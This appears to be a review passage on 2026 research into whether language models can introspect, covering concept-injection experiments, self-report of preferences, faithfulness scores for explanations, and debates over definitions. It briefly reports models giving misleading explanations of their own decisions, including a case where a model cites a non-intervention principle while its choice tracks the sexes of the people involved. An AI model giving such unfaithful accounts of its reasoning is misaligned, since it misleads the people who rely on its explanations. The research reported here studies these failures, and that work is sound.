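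It is less clear what the models base their reports on. Training may have stored a fact such as "this character dislikes noise" alongside the disposition to choose quiet condos, and the report may draw on the fact alone. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) attributes to Morris and Plunkett the general worry that a report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes, if some parallel structure happens to match that state.

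Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for this difference in the network. They found that long training on choices alone could lead a model to report its preferences accurately. They then estimated how much each part of the network contributed to choosing and to reporting. Choosing and reporting relied on more similar parts in models that reported accurately than in models that did not. The representation of the preference also moved to earlier layers during training, perhaps to where the model's existing mechanisms for verbalizing could use it. If so, a state can guide behaviour for some time before the model can report it, because it is represented in too late a layer for those mechanisms to use.

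Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations that models give for single decisions. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model sees the patient and the judgement, and predicts what the first model will say about a similar patient. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

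NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The score is the gain in predictors' accuracy divided by the largest gain possible, so a rise from 70 to 79 per cent scores 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. But 5 to 15 per cent of the models' own explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 was given four men in a car's path and four women in the other lane. It drove on and cited a principle of not intervening, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

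Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged access to self-knowledge. Their comparison with other models supports the idea that a model's explanation contains more than an outsider would infer from the case and the answer. But the model could have got this extra information by simulating its answers to similar cases, or from general information about how it tends to answer, so the result doesn't show that it read the internal state behind that decision.

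### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put a known state into the model so that the correct report was known in advance. He obtained a vector for a concept such as bread, much as Pepper and colleagues did for Wikipedia topics, and used it to steer the model at one layer. While steering the model, he told it in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last requirement excludes cases where the model infers the injected thought from having already written about bread.

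Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Usually the model detected nothing. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one case, after Lindsey had injected "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm, so the injected state affected its words without prompting a report.

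Lindsey tested some simpler explanations. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model also did about as well (18 per cent of 50 trials) when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, so it wasn't claiming a detection just to be able to mention the injected concept. It did worse when the prompt left out the explanation of the set-up and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. In that case, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injection.

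In another experiment, Lindsey wrote a word into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called an out-of-place "bread" an accident. If he had injected the vector for bread before the word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word did not have this effect. The model's judgement therefore depended on an earlier activation and on whether its content matched the word. A simple check of how likely the word was, given the model's earlier activations, could produce this result, because the injection would make "bread" less surprising.

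In these trials, the researcher knew what the vector stood for, but the model received only the vector, with no decoding key. When the model named bread correctly, its own weights had decoded the vector. This is unsurprising, because adding a bread vector to a late layer makes almost any language model more likely to write "bread", much as the logit lens would predict. Lindsey considers detection more interesting. A bread vector has no obvious connection with the claim that someone has injected a thought.

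### Noticing that something is wrong without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, separated the two halves. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9 per cent of injections but correctly named only 13.9 per cent. Llama detected 31.7 per cent and named 12.9 per cent. Neither model gave a false alarm in a few dozen trials without an injection. (The rates leave out incoherent answers, which were common at some settings.)

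Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept was injected. If the model had a vague impression of the injected concept, one would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects that something is unusual, and that the continuing injection later pushes the right word into its answer. Three further results support this. When they placed the injected word in the conversation beforehand, correct naming improved more than detection. When they stopped injecting before the answer began, detection barely changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often if the injection was in the middle or late layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer.

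The difference matters a lot for the question of decoding keys, because a yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, while identifying one of 821 concepts takes about 9.7 bits. On this account, the models get some of that one bit through a process that could count as introspective, and the rest of the information comes from ordinary steering.

Even the detection claims need careful interpretation. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. In 29 per cent of trials at one of the better settings, it claimed to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent it agreed that someone was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed an injected thought of its own more often than either, so some of the effect remains after these controls.

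Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced a mechanism in Gemma 3 27B that explains how a model could detect a disturbance and lose its content. They found "gate" features in later layers that make the model answer no by default. Many "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers each respond to disturbances in some direction, and together they suppress the gates. Suppose, in a much simplified version, that an injection shifts two numbers by a and b, and the gate's activation is

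gate = max(0, 10 − |a| − |b|).

Without an injection, the gate is at 10 and the model outputs "no". The injections (8, 0), (0, 8) and (−8, 0) each lower the gate to 2. A later layer that receives only the gate's value can detect that an injection occurred, but not which of the three it was.

Restoring the top-ranked gates to their normal activity cut the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When the researchers forced the model to name a concept, the same intervention reduced correct answers only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent, so naming relies largely on other pathways. They also found that the length of the injected vector does not explain which concepts the model detects, which counts against the simple threshold rule.

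The ability to detect injected thoughts appeared during training unrelated to injections. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma reported detecting a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training also seems to suppress true reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, but false alarms rose to 7.3 per cent of trials.

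Rivera and Africa (2026), whose results Macar and colleagues summarise, trained a model directly on injections. The model detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections of new concepts and named 71.2 per cent, with no false alarms. This training pairs vectors with words, so it supplies the kind of key that verbalizers receive. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that models with as few as two or three billion parameters have some ability without this help, while models with one billion did no better than chance.

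A model may not report an internal state even when that state strongly affects its behaviour. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected state associated with pain changed what a model did, and the researchers could still decode it at the point where the model formed its answer. The model could also learn to name the state without error. But when asked about the state, it gave no more reports than in matched controls, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

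### Telling an injection from a suggestive prompt

Lindsey ran trials with and without an injection, so "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" were true in the same trials. His success rate can't show which of the two the model's answers reflected. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and had to relate everything to it.

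The experiment had two forms. In one, the model could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened. In the other, it could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table gives some of the results as the percentage of trials in which the model reported an injection.

| Model | Nothing done | Injection | Suggestive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, two options | 0 | 10.9 | 48.5 |
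| Llama 3.1 8B, two options | 19.6 | 35.8 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three options, alternative wording | 11.7 | 40.2 | 17.3 |

Like Claude, Gemma never raised a false alarm in ordinary trials, but it mistook a suggestive prompt for an injection far more often than it detected a real one. The two-option form gave it no way to say that the prompt was strange, but even with three options, the models could not reliably tell suggestive prompts from injections. Under the main wording, Llama 3.1 70B was near chance and chose "injection" disproportionately often, while Qwen 3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

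The last row of the table is slightly more favourable to the model than Singh and colleagues' conclusion. With that wording, Llama 70B reported an injection more than twice as often for real injections as for suggestive prompts. But it attributed 37.6 per cent of the real injections to the prompt, nearly as many as it identified correctly, and results varied widely between concepts.

The choice of layer may also have made the task harder. Singh and colleagues used the layer at which each model detected injections best, which for Llama 70B was layer 2 of 80. A change that early resembles a change to the input itself, whereas Lindsey injected two thirds of the way through the model. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude, because outsiders have no access to its activations. Their result shows that success with two options could come from a general sensitivity to oddity. It leaves open whether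 any model can tell where the oddity came from, and they say that training could probably teach the distinction.

### Is a weaker kind of introspection enough?

Defenders of a functional notion of introspection can accept most of this. Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes. This dependence must be internal, without the model reading its own earlier output. He also requires the model to represent the state internally *as* a state, but acknowledges that his evidence for this is indirect. He allows that the model may register only that a thought was unusual for its context. On that view, anomaly detection is a limited form of introspective awareness rather than a rival explanation. Singh and colleagues concede that the researchers they criticise define their aims functionally, but object to the stronger reading that a phrase like "introspective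 awareness" invites.

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition: a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. They follow philosophers who doubt that even people have immediate, privileged access to their own minds. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that this definition omits what makes introspection useful. They require the process to be more reliable than any that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less.

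These definitions can classify the same report differently, as when a model reports its sampling temperature. Temperature is a number T by which software divides a model's scores before turning them into probabilities. In the tiny model that illustrated the logit lens, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "spider" from 73 to 88 per cent, and raising T to 2 lowers it to 59 per cent. A high temperature therefore makes the text more erratic. A model could notice that its last paragraph was erratic and correctly report a high temperature. The setting caused the report, so the report would meet the lightweight definition if temperature counts as part of the model. But it would not count as introspection on the stricter definition, because another model could reach the same conclusion from the same paragraph with no more computation.

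Temperature is also external to the network. It acts on the scores after the last layer has produced them, and it can influence later activations only through the words it helps to select. A model therefore could not detect the setting from its own states before it had written something. An injected vector, by contrast, is present in the activations before the model starts its answer.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses this difference by keeping the visible text fixed and changing only the activations and the position of the injection. It argues that, before answering, the model processes information about its internal state and regulates whether to express it. It calls this a functional form of metacognition.

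According to Singh and colleagues, the evidence that a state represents "my processing is abnormal" would be stronger if the state responded to many kinds of abnormality and the model also used it for other purposes, such as hedging an unreliable answer. Researchers should also separate the state from the cue that triggers it. If a detector seems to respond to the length of an activation, they can lengthen an activation without tampering with its content, then tamper with the content while keeping the length fixed.
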